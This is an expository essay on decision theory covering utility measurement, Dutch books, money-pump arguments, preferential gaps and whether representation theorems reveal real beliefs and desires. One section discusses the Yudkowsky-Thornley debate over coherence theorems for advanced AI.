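Wakker and Deneffe tested the trade-off method with sums of money and, on 41 subjects, with years of life. People were more averse to risk with years of life, but the method gave similarly curved utility for both. Wakker and Deneffe concluded that the extra risk aversion comes from larger departures from expected utility. Suppose, for example, that someone values every pound equally and every year equally, but gives the better prize in an even gamble a weight of 0.4 for money and 0.3 for years. She will exchange an even chance of £100 or nothing for £40, and an even chance of 20 more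 years or none for 6. Under bisection, extra years would appear to lose their value faster than extra pounds, but the trade-off method would give a straight line for both.

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* acknowledges that the method takes a few more questions and uses somewhat more complicated gambles. Each answer also becomes part of the next question, so a mistake carries over to all the later amounts. If the agent said £36 instead of £35, her next answers would be £51 and £66. With real prizes, she might overstate her first answer to get better offers later. Davidson and colleagues had a similar worry, since their subjects could tell that their choices influenced later offers.

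Trade-offs can also serve as a test of expected utility. Köbberling and Wakker base an alternative to Savage's axioms on a way of measuring utility. In our example, two equal steps stay equal wherever we measure them if the agent maximises expected utility, but for the pessimistic agent they stay equal only while the prizes keep their ranks.

### A midpoint that allows for the weight

Ghirardato and colleagues' 2003 preference midpoint also gives the right answer for this agent. We found earlier that it doesn't depend on her degree of belief in the event, and it doesn't depend on her decision weight either.

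To find the midpoint of £100 and £0, the observer tries out some amount z between them. They ask what sure amount she likes as much as an even chance of £100 or z, and what sure amount she likes as much as an even chance of z or £0. They then offer her an even chance of those two sure amounts. If she likes it as much as an even chance of £100 or £0, then z is the midpoint.

If the observer tries z = £40, the two sure amounts are £64 and £16, and the gamble between them is worth £35.20. This is less than the £40 she would give for the original gamble. These same numbers contradicted each other in the bisection, but here they show that z is too low, so the observer tries a higher amount. With z = £50, the sure amounts are £70 and £20, and the gamble between them is worth 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 20 = £40, the same as the original gamble. So the observer correctly finds that £50 is the midpoint.

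This works for any weight strictly between 0 and 1. The first sure amount is always the higher of the two, because £100 is better than z and z is better than £0. It therefore gets the better prize's weight in the final gamble, and our earlier equation for the midpoint still holds with her decision weight in place of her degree of belief. We can cancel the weight because the preference midpoint applies it at both stages, whereas ordinary bisection applies it once and treats it as one half.

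This method uses sure amounts, so a dislike of suspense can distort it. Suppose the agent also values every gamble at £2.40 less than before because she hates waiting for the result. The original gamble is then worth £37.60 to her. The penalty affects both the sure amounts and the final gamble, so the observer has to raise z to £55 to compensate. The trade-off method is safer for someone like this, but it builds a scale upwards from a starting point and doesn't directly find the midpoint of two chosen prizes.

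### Separating belief from attitude to risk

Even with the right utilities, Ramsey's formula for degrees of belief gives the wrong answer for this agent. If she believes to degree 0.75 that it will rain, a gamble that pays £100 if it rains and nothing otherwise is worth r(0.75) × 100, or £67.50, to her. The formula therefore gives her decision weight, 0.675, as her degree of belief. In a more extreme example from Neth, Bob values money linearly and thinks a coin is fair, but will pay only 10 cents for a bet that wins him a dollar on heads. Ramsey's formula would put his belief in heads at 0.1.

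This may affect Davidson and colleagues' one attempt to measure belief. They told students that a four-sided die was as fair as a die can be, and measured how strongly each student believed that a particular side would come up. Five of the seven students gave consistent results. For four of those five, the measured degree of belief was below 0.25, and the midpoints of the five students' ranges averaged 0.206. The experiment can't show whether the students were less confident than the true odds warranted, or believed the odds and gave the better prize less weight.

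Neth's solution begins with the exchange test, which still works. If an agent doesn't mind whether the better prize is on P or on not-P, then r(bel(P)) = r(bel(not-P)). Since r is strictly increasing, two different degrees of belief can't have the same weight, so bel(P) and bel(not-P) must be equal. Neth takes degrees of belief to be probabilities, so each is one half.

We can extend the test from two possibilities to any number. Suppose a lottery has 100 tickets, and the agent doesn't mind which one has to win for her to get the prize. By the same reasoning, she thinks that all the tickets are equally likely to win. She therefore believes to degree 0.01 that any particular ticket will win, and to degree 0.75 that the winner will be among the first 75. This gives the observer events with known degrees of belief, which they can use in two ways:

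1. They can compare her bets on rain with her bets on the tickets. If she would as soon stake a prize on rain as on the first 75 tickets, she believes in rain to degree 0.75. If no number of tickets matches exactly, a larger lottery gives a narrower range.
2. They can find the function r first. If an even bet on the tickets is worth 0.4 of the way from the worse prize to the better, then r(0.5) is 0.4. After enough such questions, the observer can work backwards from her decision weight for rain. In our example, 0.6p + 0.4p² = 0.675, so p is 0.75.

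The first way is simpler, and it resembles Savage's method of measuring belief more than Ramsey's. The observer only needs to know that the agent prefers one prize to the other, and doesn't need to know r or any utilities. The second is closer to Ramsey's procedure but needs infinitely many questions to determine r completely, as Neth admits. Both also assume that she would regard lotteries of any size as fair. Ramsey didn't need this assumption, but it seems milder than his assumption that there is an outcome at every point on the utility scale.

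The second way works only if the observer already knows the agent's utilities. Neth points out that we can find these utilities from comparisons in which the prizes keep their ranks, and the trade-off method provides such comparisons.

Risk-weighted utility still can't explain Ellsberg's urns. The woman doesn't mind which colour she bets on in either urn, so by Neth's argument she believes red to degree one half in both. Because r(0.5) is a single number, she should find a bet on red equally good with either urn. To represent her preference, we need different weights for known and unknown chances. Several models use different weights but assume that utility is the same for both kinds of chance. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extend the trade-off method to test that assumption in *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*. This works because an observer can build a separate utility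 scale with each urn, and the weights cancel within each scale even if they differ between the urns.

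## Whether coherent preferences must satisfy the axioms

Decision theorists also use representation theorems to argue about how people *ought* to choose. The argument has three steps:

1. A rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.
2. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there are utilities and degrees of belief such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.
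3. So we can describe every rational agent as maximising expected utility.

Step 2 is the representation theorem, which can be proved. The dispute is about step 1, the claim that coherent preferences must satisfy the axioms. Breaking an axiom may make a person's utilities and beliefs difficult to measure without making the person irrational.

### Two uses for the same axioms

Bradley thinks decision theorists have neglected the difference between treating the axioms as conditions for measurement and treating them as requirements of reason. On the first reading, the theorem gives conditions under which an observer can work out an agent's utilities and beliefs from her preferences. An agent who doesn't meet those conditions need not be irrational. On the second reading, the theorem shows what we commit ourselves to by accepting the axioms.

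On Bradley's reading, Ramsey was trying to solve the problem of measurement and offered little argument that people should choose by expected utility. This weakens his claim that the laws of probability are laws of consistency for partial belief, because he assumes the expected-utility rule to derive them.

Ramsey also gave a short argument that doesn't rely on the axioms. He wrote that if someone's degrees of belief broke the laws of probability, her choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he thought absurd. A cunning opponent could then arrange a set of bets on which she would lose overall whatever happened.

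### A sure loss at the races

Suppose the woman with the free Saturday has the non-additive beliefs from our earlier three-horse race, 0.2 for each horse and 0.8 for each pair. Call the horses Ajax, Bella and Comet. Suppose also that every pound is worth the same to her, and that she will buy or sell a ticket that pays £10 if it wins for £10 times her degree of belief that it will win. She therefore values a ticket on one horse at £2 and a ticket on a pair at £8.

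A bookmaker sells her a ticket on "Ajax or Bella" for £8. He also buys a ticket on Ajax and a ticket on Bella from her, for £2 each. She has paid £4 more than she has received, and the race can't win it back:

| Winner | She collects on the pair | She pays on the single tickets | Her total, including the £4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajax | £10 | £10 | −£4 |
| Bella | £10 | £10 | −£4 |
| Comet | £0 | £0 | −£4 |

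A set of bets like this is called a *Dutch book*. The example also illustrates Ramsey's remark about the form of the options. A ticket on Ajax and a ticket on Bella together pay exactly what a ticket on the pair pays, but she values this prospect at £4 when it is offered as two tickets and £8 when it is offered as one. If she valued the pair ticket at less than the two single tickets, the bookmaker could profit by reversing the bets.

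In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved that people whose beliefs obey the laws of probability can't be guaranteed to lose money on a finite number of bets at prices that match those beliefs. If they could, avoiding a guaranteed loss would be no reason to obey the laws.

The connection between the sure loss and rationality is less clear. The woman can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could even reverse the bets and give her £4 whatever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's answer to this last point, which is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Consistent people can then also make a sure profit from a foolish bookmaker, but only inconsistent people will accept a sure loss.

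Beliefs about mathematics and logic raise another difficulty. Suppose someone who hasn't checked every line of a long calculation is 0.9 confident that it is correct, and it is. They will sell a ticket that pays £10 if the calculation is correct for £9, so they are bound to lose £1. But their level of confidence may be sensible, so being open to a sure loss doesn't always show that a belief is unreasonable.

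Ramsey's remark about presentation seems a better basis for the argument than the loss. The woman at the races would be inconsistent even if she never bet, because she would still value the same prospect in two different ways. But this also depends on the assumption that the value of two tickets together is the sum of their separate values.

Someone who rejects expected utility need not agree. The pessimistic agent who gave the better prize of an even-odds gamble a weight of 0.4 puts a value of £40 on a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and the same value on a ticket that pays £100 if it lands tails. If she owns both, she is certain of £100, so she will ask £60 for the first ticket she sells and £40 for the second, and lose nothing.

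### Paying to go round in a circle

For preferences, the corresponding argument is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her with less than she began with. Suppose the woman prefers the mountains to the seaside, the seaside to the city, and the city to the mountains, and will pay £1 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers. Starting with a ticket to the mountains, she pays £1 to exchange it for one to the city, £1 to exchange that for one to the seaside, and £1 to exchange that for one to the mountains. She now has the ticket she started with and is £3 poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) tells a similar story about a dean who collects $60 from a new professor by offering him three contracts in rotation.

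The simple version fails if she knows about all three trades in advance. She can see that if she swaps the city ticket for the seaside one, she will then pay to exchange that for the mountains, which she likes less than the city. She therefore makes only the first trade, because she prefers paying £1 for the city to keeping the mountains.

Gustafsson has another scheme that works even if she looks ahead. She again starts with the mountains, and knows that she will get these offers in order until she accepts one:

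1. Pay £1 and keep the mountains.
2. Exchange the mountains for the seaside.
3. Exchange the mountains for the city.

If she refused all three offers, she would keep the mountains for nothing. But she knows she would accept the third, because she prefers the city to the mountains. Refusing the second offer would therefore lead to the city, and she prefers the seaside to the city, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to the seaside. She prefers the mountains to the seaside even at a cost of £1, so she accepts the first offer and pays £1 for the mountains.

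Gustafsson faults the agent's cyclic preferences, which prevent her from trusting herself to refuse the other offers. He doesn't criticise her first choice, because it makes sense given what she expects to do later.

She might resolve to refuse every offer. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, argues that people can avoid exploitation without giving up their cyclic preferences, and that a newer, "synchronic" version of the pump faces the same kind of objection. Gustafsson rules out such resolutions by assuming *decision-tree separability*, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get. The principle is persuasive here because, when the third offer arrives, keeping the resolution would require the woman to turn down the city and settle for the mountains, although she prefers the city and nothing else is still at stake.

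She might also deny that her preferences form a cycle. In one of Gustafsson's examples, a man prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Perhaps he thinks that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. Staying at home is then a different outcome in each case, so his preferences contain no cycle.

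If every difference in circumstances counted as a different outcome, nobody's preferences would ever be cyclic. Gustafsson therefore counts outcomes as different only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. This seems right, but it means we need a view about what it is rational to care about before we can find a cycle.

### When the indifferences don't add up

As in the earlier lunch example, the woman may be indifferent between a short lunch and a medium one, and between a medium lunch and a long one, but prefer the long lunch to the short one. Her indifference is then not transitive, but her preferences contain no cycle, so the scheme with three offers doesn't apply directly.

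Gustafsson gets a cycle by combining the outcomes into gambles. Let the winner of the race decide which lunch she gets:

| Gamble | Ajax wins | Bella wins | Comet wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Short | Medium | Long |
| G2 | Medium | Long | Short |
| G3 | Long | Short | Medium |

If Ajax or Bella wins, she is indifferent between the lunches she gets from G1 and G2, and if Comet wins, G1 gives her the better one. So G1 is never worse than G2 and may be better, and presumably she should prefer it. By the same reasoning, she should prefer G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. We can then make her the three offers, with gambles in place of outings.

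The argument requires her to prefer one gamble to another if it is at least as good whichever horse wins and better for at least one possible winner. Few people would deny this, although someone who can't tell a medium lunch from a long one might not trust their indifferences enough to reason from them. The argument also applies only to someone who can compare every pair of options, as the completeness axiom requires.

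### Why transitive differences don't persuade

It is harder to argue for the axiom that equality of differences is transitive. Bradley thinks it has little appeal to anyone who doesn't already accept expected utility.

The pessimistic agent breaks the axiom, but no series of simple exchanges will pump money out of her. She can put a cash value on every gamble, and she pays for an exchange only if the new gamble is worth more to her than the old one and the payment together, so she never pays to return to where she started.

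To exploit such an agent, we need to trade with her both before and after she learns something. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky 2017) describes a scheme based on a version of Allais's choices. Suppose she prefers $1 million for certain (A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (B), but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. We toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If tails, she gets A or B, depending on a switch, which is set to A.

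Before the toss, A gives her a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays a cent to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, A gives her a certain $1 million and B a 90% chance of $5 million, and she pays another cent to move the switch back to A.

As with the outings, she can protect herself by looking ahead. She knows she would move the switch back after tails, so she doesn't pay to move it. But suppose moving the switch is free, and we offer to lock it at B before the toss if she pays one cent. She will accept, because otherwise she expects to end up with A. Yet she could have had the same result for free by moving the switch to B and leaving it there.

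An agent who can stick to a plan doesn't need the lock, so the scheme works only if decision-tree separability is correct. Someone who finds separability convincing may be persuaded by the scheme to maximise expected utility. She will then accept transitive differences as a consequence, but that axiom will have played no part in persuading her.

### What nobody is obliged to have

Sure-loss arguments can't support Ramsey's structural axioms. As we saw, if the woman could think of only the five outings, she would break the midpoint axiom even if she maximised expected utility. But Gustafsson argues that people who maximise expected utility and look ahead can't be exploited, even by an endless series of offers. If so, lacking a midpoint can't make her exploitable.

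The same applies to half-probability propositions. Suppose the woman is unsure only about whether the early train will run, and believes to degree 0.6 that it will. Then there is no proposition she considers exactly as likely as not, and it would be odd to tell her that she ought to find one. So step 1 of the argument is false if it covers the structural axioms.

One reply is to weaken step 1. Perhaps rational preferences need only be *extendable*, meaning that we could satisfy every axiom by adding outcomes, propositions, and preferences about them, without changing any preference the agent already has. We could extend the woman's preferences by adding a coin toss and outcomes at all the missing utilities. The theorem then gives us utilities and degrees of belief for the extended preferences, and we keep the ones that concern the outings and the train.

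This saves step 3, but the utilities and degrees of belief may no longer be unique. Suppose she has preferences only about the mountains (M), the city (C), home (H) and the gamble (M if R; H if not), where R is the proposition that the early train runs. She prefers the mountains to the gamble, the gamble to the city, and the city to home. With M at 1 and H at 0, one extension of her preferences gives the city a utility of 0.5 and makes bel(R) 0.6. Another gives the city 0.2 and makes bel(R) 0.3. Any numbers between 0 and 1 will do, as long as bel(R) is greater than the city's utility. We can therefore describe her as maximising expected utility without being able to measure her confidence in the train, as Ramsey wanted to.

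Extendability is still a real restriction. In 1959 the mathematicians Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg published an example that we can turn into bets on a race between five horses. Suppose the woman prefers to stake a prize on

- 1 or 3 rather than 4
- 1 or 4 rather than 2 or 3
- 3 or 4 rather than 1 or 5
- 2 or 5 rather than 1, 3 or 4.

These preferences can belong to a complete and transitive ranking of all possible bets, in which adding the same horse to both sides of a comparison never changes which bet she prefers. But no probabilities fit them. If we add up the probabilities of the bets she prefers, we count horses 1, 3 and 4 twice and horses 2 and 5 once. The bets she rejects give the same total, but their total should be smaller, because each bet she prefers is supposed to be more probable than the one she rejects.

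Her preferences can lead her to a sure loss. Suppose she owns tickets on the four bets she likes less, and pays a penny to exchange each one for the bet she prefers. Whichever horse wins, her new tickets pay the same total as the old ones would have, and she is 4p poorer. This gives her some reason to have extendable preferences, if she is willing to consider the four exchanges separately.

The reply doesn't help with the consistency axioms, because preferences over the enlarged set of outcomes must satisfy those too. The pessimistic agent's preferences already violate the transitivity of differences, and adding outcomes won't change that.

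### Options that the agent can't compare

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the woman can choose between the mountains and a visit to her sister (V), and she prefers neither. She would prefer the day in the mountains with a free lunch to the same day without it, but she still has no preference between the mountains with lunch and the visit. Her preferences therefore violate completeness, because if she were indifferent between the mountains and the visit, she would prefer the mountains with lunch to the visit.

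If she were indifferent between the mountains and the visit, she should prefer the mountains with lunch to the visit. She does not, so she has a *preferential gap* instead. No utility for the visit can represent this, because it would have to equal both the utility of the mountains and the higher utility of the mountains with lunch.

Having to choose doesn't make the woman's preferences complete, since she can pick an option without thinking it at least as good as the other. Gustafsson replies that completeness doesn't require a person to have ranked every pair in advance. She needs only a way of reaching a ranking when she compares two options, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing the answer to every sum. But the woman may have compared the mountains with the visit as carefully as she can and still have no ranking.

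Suppose she has a ticket to the mountains, and someone tries to exploit her by offering to exchange it for the visit. If she accepts, she can then exchange the visit for the mountains less £1. She prefers the mountains to the mountains less £1, but has no preference between either of these and the visit. She might therefore make both exchanges and lose £1, but her preferences don't force her to make either.

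Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a rule that protects her by forbidding any option worse than one she has already turned down. If she has given up the mountains for the visit, she refuses to swap the visit for the mountains less £1. She has no preference between those two options, so the rule doesn't make her act against her preferences.

Suppose an agent never chooses an option worse than one she has already turned down. Thornley shows that this rule never requires her to choose against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. For example, suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. If she preferred Y to Z, then Z would also be worse than X. Turning down X could then only have led to something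 worse, so with foresight she wouldn't have turned it down.

The assumption of foresight matters. Suppose she turns down the mountains for the visit, but her sister then falls ill and she has to choose between the garden and home. Both are worse than the mountains, so the rule forbids both. Thornley would answer that an agent who loses out because she didn't know what was coming need not have defective preferences.

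Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for preferential gaps. The woman starts with the mountains and again gets a series of offers until she accepts one:

1. Pay £1 and keep the mountains.
2. Pay £2 and keep the mountains.
3. Exchange the mountains for the visit.
4. Pay £1 and exchange the mountains for the visit.

If she refuses all four, she keeps the mountains for nothing. Suppose none of these payments is enough to give her a preference between the mountains and the visit. She reasons backwards:

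- At the fourth offer, she might choose either the mountains or the visit less £1.
- At the third offer, refusing might leave her with the visit less £1, which is worse than the visit, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the visit. As a precaution, she would accept the visit.
- At the second offer, she would therefore be choosing between the mountains less £2 and the visit, and might choose either.
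- At the first offer, refusing might leave her with the mountains less £2, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the mountains less £1. As a precaution, she pays £1.

This time Gustafsson's principle of precaution requires each step that costs her money. But Thornley's rule still protects her. Once she has refused to pay £1 for the mountains, she won't pay £2. If she then refuses the visit, she won't pay £1 for it. So she can refuse the first offer, knowing that she will end up with either the mountains or the visit without paying anything.

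Gustafsson would object that the rule breaks decision-tree separability. Two people with the same preferences might each face a choice between the visit and the mountains less £2, when only one of them has turned down the mountains less £1. On this objection, that option should not affect her choice now because she can no longer get it, and Gustafsson compares it to a sunk cost.

This objection seems weaker here than for cyclic preferences, where the woman could avoid the pump only by turning down an option she preferred. In this case her preferences don't settle the choice, and she can let her earlier choices settle it without turning down an option she prefers. If this is right, money pumps don't show that preferences must be complete.

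That would also weaken the case for the other axioms. Thornley points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Even with that assumption, Gustafsson claims only something close to a money-pump argument for continuity. The case against strict cycles is more secure because someone with a cycle of strict preferences can compare all the options in it, so the scheme with three offers doesn't need completeness as a separate assumption.

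### The dispute about advanced AI

Yudkowsky and Thornley were both writing about advanced AI systems. Yudkowsky argues that if a powerful system isn't visibly wasting things it wants, we can expect it to look to us as if it had probabilities and a utility function. One of his examples is an agent that thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails. It values a bet paying 0.8 of an apple on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it will trade a whole apple for the bet and end up with 0.8 either way. Yudkowsky calls such examples intuitive illustrations rather than proofs, and refers to a large family of "coherence theorems". For the full argument he points to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns policies for choosing actions based on observations. Thornley replies that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent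 must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey and Bolker aren't about losses, and Dutch books restrict only beliefs. Wald's theorem does concern policies that do worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

A commenter on Thornley's essay answered with a short proof that an agent who puts a price on every exchange, and can't be pumped for money, has no cyclic preferences. The commenter acknowledged that pricing every exchange assumes completeness. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and expected utility requires more than that. The two agreed about the mathematics, but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake by leaving completeness unstated.

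## Whether a representation reveals real beliefs and desires

If an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom, exactly one function bel fits them, and des is unique apart from its zero and unit. This uniqueness holds only among descriptions that use probabilities and the expected-utility rule. Under other rules, other numbers fit the same preferences just as well. Uniqueness alone therefore does not establish that bel and des measure how confident she is and how strongly she desires things.

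### Two other descriptions of the same preferences

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences which fit subjective probabilities also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example puts belief on a scale from 1 to 10:

b = 9 × bel + 1.

The woman with the free Saturday believes to degree 0.6 that the early train will run (R), so b(R) is 6.4 and b(not-R) is 4.6. These add up to 11, although a certain truth gets only 10. To value a gamble with these numbers, we subtract 1 from each degree of belief before multiplying:

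(b(R) − 1) × des(prize if R) + (b(not-R) − 1) × des(prize if not-R).

Since b − 1 is 9 × bel, every option gets nine times its expected utility, and the ranking stays the same.

We can also keep bel and replace des with e^des, where e is about 2.718. Instead of averaging the new utilities, we raise each one to the power of the corresponding degree of belief and multiply the results, which gives a weighted geometric mean. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the result is e raised to the original expected utility, which again preserves the ranking.

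Suppose the woman will go to the mountains (M) if the train runs and sit in the garden (G) if it doesn't. The three descriptions give these values:

| Option | Expected utility | 1-to-10 scale | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside for certain | 0.75 | 9 × 0.75 = 6.75 | e^0.75 = 2.12 |
| (M if R; G if not) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70 | 5.4 × 1 + 3.6 × 0.25 = 6.30 | 2.72^0.6 × 1.28^0.4 = 2.01 |
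| City for certain | 0.50 | 9 × 0.50 = 4.50 | e^0.50 = 1.65 |

The gamble ranks between the seaside and the city under every description, but the gaps between the outings differ. With des, the step from the city to the seaside equals the step from the seaside to the mountains. With e^des, the steps are 0.47 and 0.60, and the ratios are equal instead, with each outing worth 1.28 times the one below it. Ramsey's indifferences therefore reveal equal differences only if we assume the agent averages.

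*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that the range from 0 to 1 is a convention of representation, not a norm of rationality. The 1-to-10 scale stretches that range and also moves the bottom from 0 to 1, so the numbers for the train running and not running no longer add up to the number for certainty. The scale therefore works only with its own rule. If we used b with the ordinary rule, a certain day at the seaside would be worth 10 × 0.75, or 7.5, but the same day described as "the seaside if the train runs, and the seaside if it doesn't" would be worth (6.4 + 4.6) × 0.75, or 8.25.

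### What the descriptions have in common

Zynda proposed that the only real features of belief are those that all these descriptions share. He thought they share only the order in which a person ranks things as more or less likely. On this view, it is a fact that the woman thinks the train more likely to run than not, but not that she thinks so to degree 0.6.

The order of a person's degrees of belief does not seem to be enough to settle what they will choose, even when their utilities are known. Two people could share the woman's utilities and both think R more likely than not, one to degree 0.6 and the other to degree 0.8. Suppose they are offered two options. The first gives them the city if the train runs and home if it doesn't, and the second gives them the mountains if the train doesn't run and home if it does. The options are worth 0.3 and 0.4 to the less confident person, who chooses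 the second, and 0.4 and 0.2 to the more confident person, who chooses the first. Elliott uses a similar example to argue that expected-utility theory needs more than the order of degrees of belief.

His other objection is that the proposal doesn't even preserve the order. Any reversible change to the numbers gives another description, provided the rule undoes the change. For instance, we could record the woman's *doubt*, 1 − bel, and have the rule subtract it from 1. The train's running would then get a lower number than its not running. So if only the features shared by all these descriptions were real, almost nothing about belief would be real.

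Elliott concludes that we have to interpret the beliefs, the utilities and the rule together. Force equals mass times acceleration in the usual units. If we recorded each acceleration a as 2^a, we would have to write the law with a logarithm, but the physics would be the same. Likewise, 6.4 on the 1-to-10 scale and 0.6 on the usual 0-to-1 scale can describe the same state of mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a 2026 draft by Elliott, develops structural realism and contrasts it with Zynda's weak realism.

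This answer addresses rival sets of numbers but assumes that the agent has a state of mind for them to describe.

### From "as if" to "is"

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that representation theorems neither define degrees of belief and utility nor justify the decision-theoretic norms that our degrees of belief should be probabilities and that we should maximise expected utility. Their basic complaint is that we can represent a thing as something it is not, as when we represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic.

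Their main example is Sherlock Holmes. Suppose he maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all of Moriarty's beliefs and desires while leaving his preferences intact. He now thinks a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and utilities, which he no longer has.

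Excluding such cases requires a further assumption that connects the numbers to the agent's mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is unjustified if it is a factual claim and uninteresting if it is a definition.

The boldest factual claim is that real people satisfy the axioms and that the resulting numbers describe them. Meacham and Weisberg challenge this claim with Allais's choices and experiments in which people's preferences seem to be intransitive. They also note that many people will leave a room to avoid a cockroach they know is harmless, and that many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. We could invent utilities to fit the shopping, perhaps by supposing that people love a good bargain. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of utility, it becomes merely "the residue of preference once belief is factored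 out", and no longer matches what we ordinarily mean by desire.

A weaker claim is that the numbers are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories, including rank-dependent utility, approximate people's choices better. An approximation also can't supply the precise definition of belief that people wanted from the theorem.

The most cautious claim is that the numbers would describe our beliefs and desires if we satisfied the axioms. Nobody has evidence for this, because psychologists know of no one who satisfies the axioms perfectly, and people might come to satisfy them in many ways. Meacham and Weisberg compare the claim to saying that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires.

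Ramsey has a partial defence. He thought his psychological theory was most accurate for "our self-conscious or professional life", and Elliott takes him to mean the preferences people form after deliberation, when they are sober and calm. This restriction excludes the cockroach example and many lapses of willpower, but it doesn't obviously exclude the Allais choices, which people can make calmly and after deliberation.

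The alternative is to define "degree of belief" as whatever number the theorem yields. Most people break the axioms, so by this definition they have no degrees of belief. Anyone who does have them maximises expected utility automatically, so it would be pointless to advise her to do so.

### Why the norms don't follow

The conclusion of the argument from coherence was that we can describe every rational agent as maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg point out that this is weaker than saying every rational agent really does maximise it. Suppose Jones would maximise expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, by drinking the fine whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. If all his preferences match those of some possible puritan, he satisfies the axioms even though he has acted against his own desires. To criticise him, we must assume that the numbers derived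 from his preferences are his real beliefs and desires, and this assumption faces the same dilemma as before.

The philosopher David Christensen tried to replace it with a norm: if you are more confident of one proposition than another, you ought to prefer staking a desirable prize on the one you are more confident of. An agent who satisfies both this norm and the axioms must rank propositions in the same order as bel. But many functions that are not probabilities give the same order. Meacham and Weisberg's example is

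1/(1 − bel) − 2,

with infinity for propositions believed to degree 1. If the woman is 0.75 confident of rain, this function assigns 2 to rain and about −0.67 to dry weather. Rain still comes out ahead, but the numbers can be negative, have no upper limit and don't add up. The norm therefore doesn't require anyone's degrees of belief to be probabilities.

Christensen could settle for requirements on the order alone. One such requirement, familiar from Savage's theory, is that adding the same proposition to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the order if that proposition is incompatible with both sides. Meacham and Weisberg find these requirements more plausible than the preference axioms, so an argument from the axioms would do little to support them.

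### The monk who wants nothing

In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes, and therefore between all gambles. Ramsey's formula divides by the difference in utility between two prizes, which for the monk is always zero. Yet one such monk might be confident that it will rain while another is confident that it will stay dry. If so, degrees of belief can't simply be patterns in preferences.

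Elliott answers with Ramsey's description of the degree of a belief as "a causal property of it". This suggests a *functionalist* reading, on which a belief is whatever inner state plays a certain causal role. Confidence in rain, for example, is a state that typically combines with a dislike of getting wet to make people take umbrellas. The monk can be in that state even though her lack of desires stops it from affecting what she does. We could observe her degree of belief if she began to care about something, provided that this did not change her belief.

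Elliott also finds in Ramsey's essay the less flexible view that degree of belief has no precise meaning until we specify how to measure it. On that view the monk is a serious problem, because we can't carry out the measurement on her. The functionalist reading seems better for this reason, and it fits Ramsey's treatment of belief as a disposition.

Functionalists can also accept Holmes's injury as a possible malfunction. He has the same states as Moriarty because of what those states *typically* cause, even if they don't cause it in him. But then we can't be sure of a particular person's beliefs just from their preferences. Meacham and Weisberg, following Christensen, add that belief is connected to fear, anger, perception and memory as well as to preference. A functionalist can include these connections in the role of belief, but Ramsey's theorem would then describe only part of that role.

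Its description of that part need not be exactly right either. Elliott suggests that expected utility might capture how everyday psychology takes belief and desire to work, or how they *ought* to work together, even if people often depart from it.

### Explanation and convenience

Some philosophers treat degrees of belief as part of the best explanation of preferences. Suppose the woman's preferences among hundreds of gambles all fit a single degree of belief that the train will run. It would be a strange coincidence if nothing in her mind corresponded to it. The explanation also extends to new cases. If she hears that the driver is ill, she may place a lower value on every gamble that pays when the train runs. One drop in confidence explains all these changes, whereas without it we would need a separate explanation for each.

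Elliott thinks it is a mistake to demand that the theorem prove such an explanation. We could prove a theorem about when momentum behaves as if mass and velocity determined it, but the theorem wouldn't establish that they do. As with the thermometer, we assume this before we measure.

Meacham and Weisberg would accept much of this. They regard degrees of belief as theoretical notions for psychologists to investigate, and they think differences of degree help to explain behaviour. For example, nobody hesitates when choosing whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but most people would need a moment to choose between staking it on Bush being an alien and on Dick Cheney being one. But they argue that the evidence has to come from psychology, not from the theorem, and they think the psychological evidence favours rivals to expected utility.

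Another response is to give up the claim that the numbers describe anything inside the agent, and to treat bel and des as a convenient summary of her preferences. The bank machine and Holmes then pose no difficulty, because no one is claiming to know what goes on inside them.

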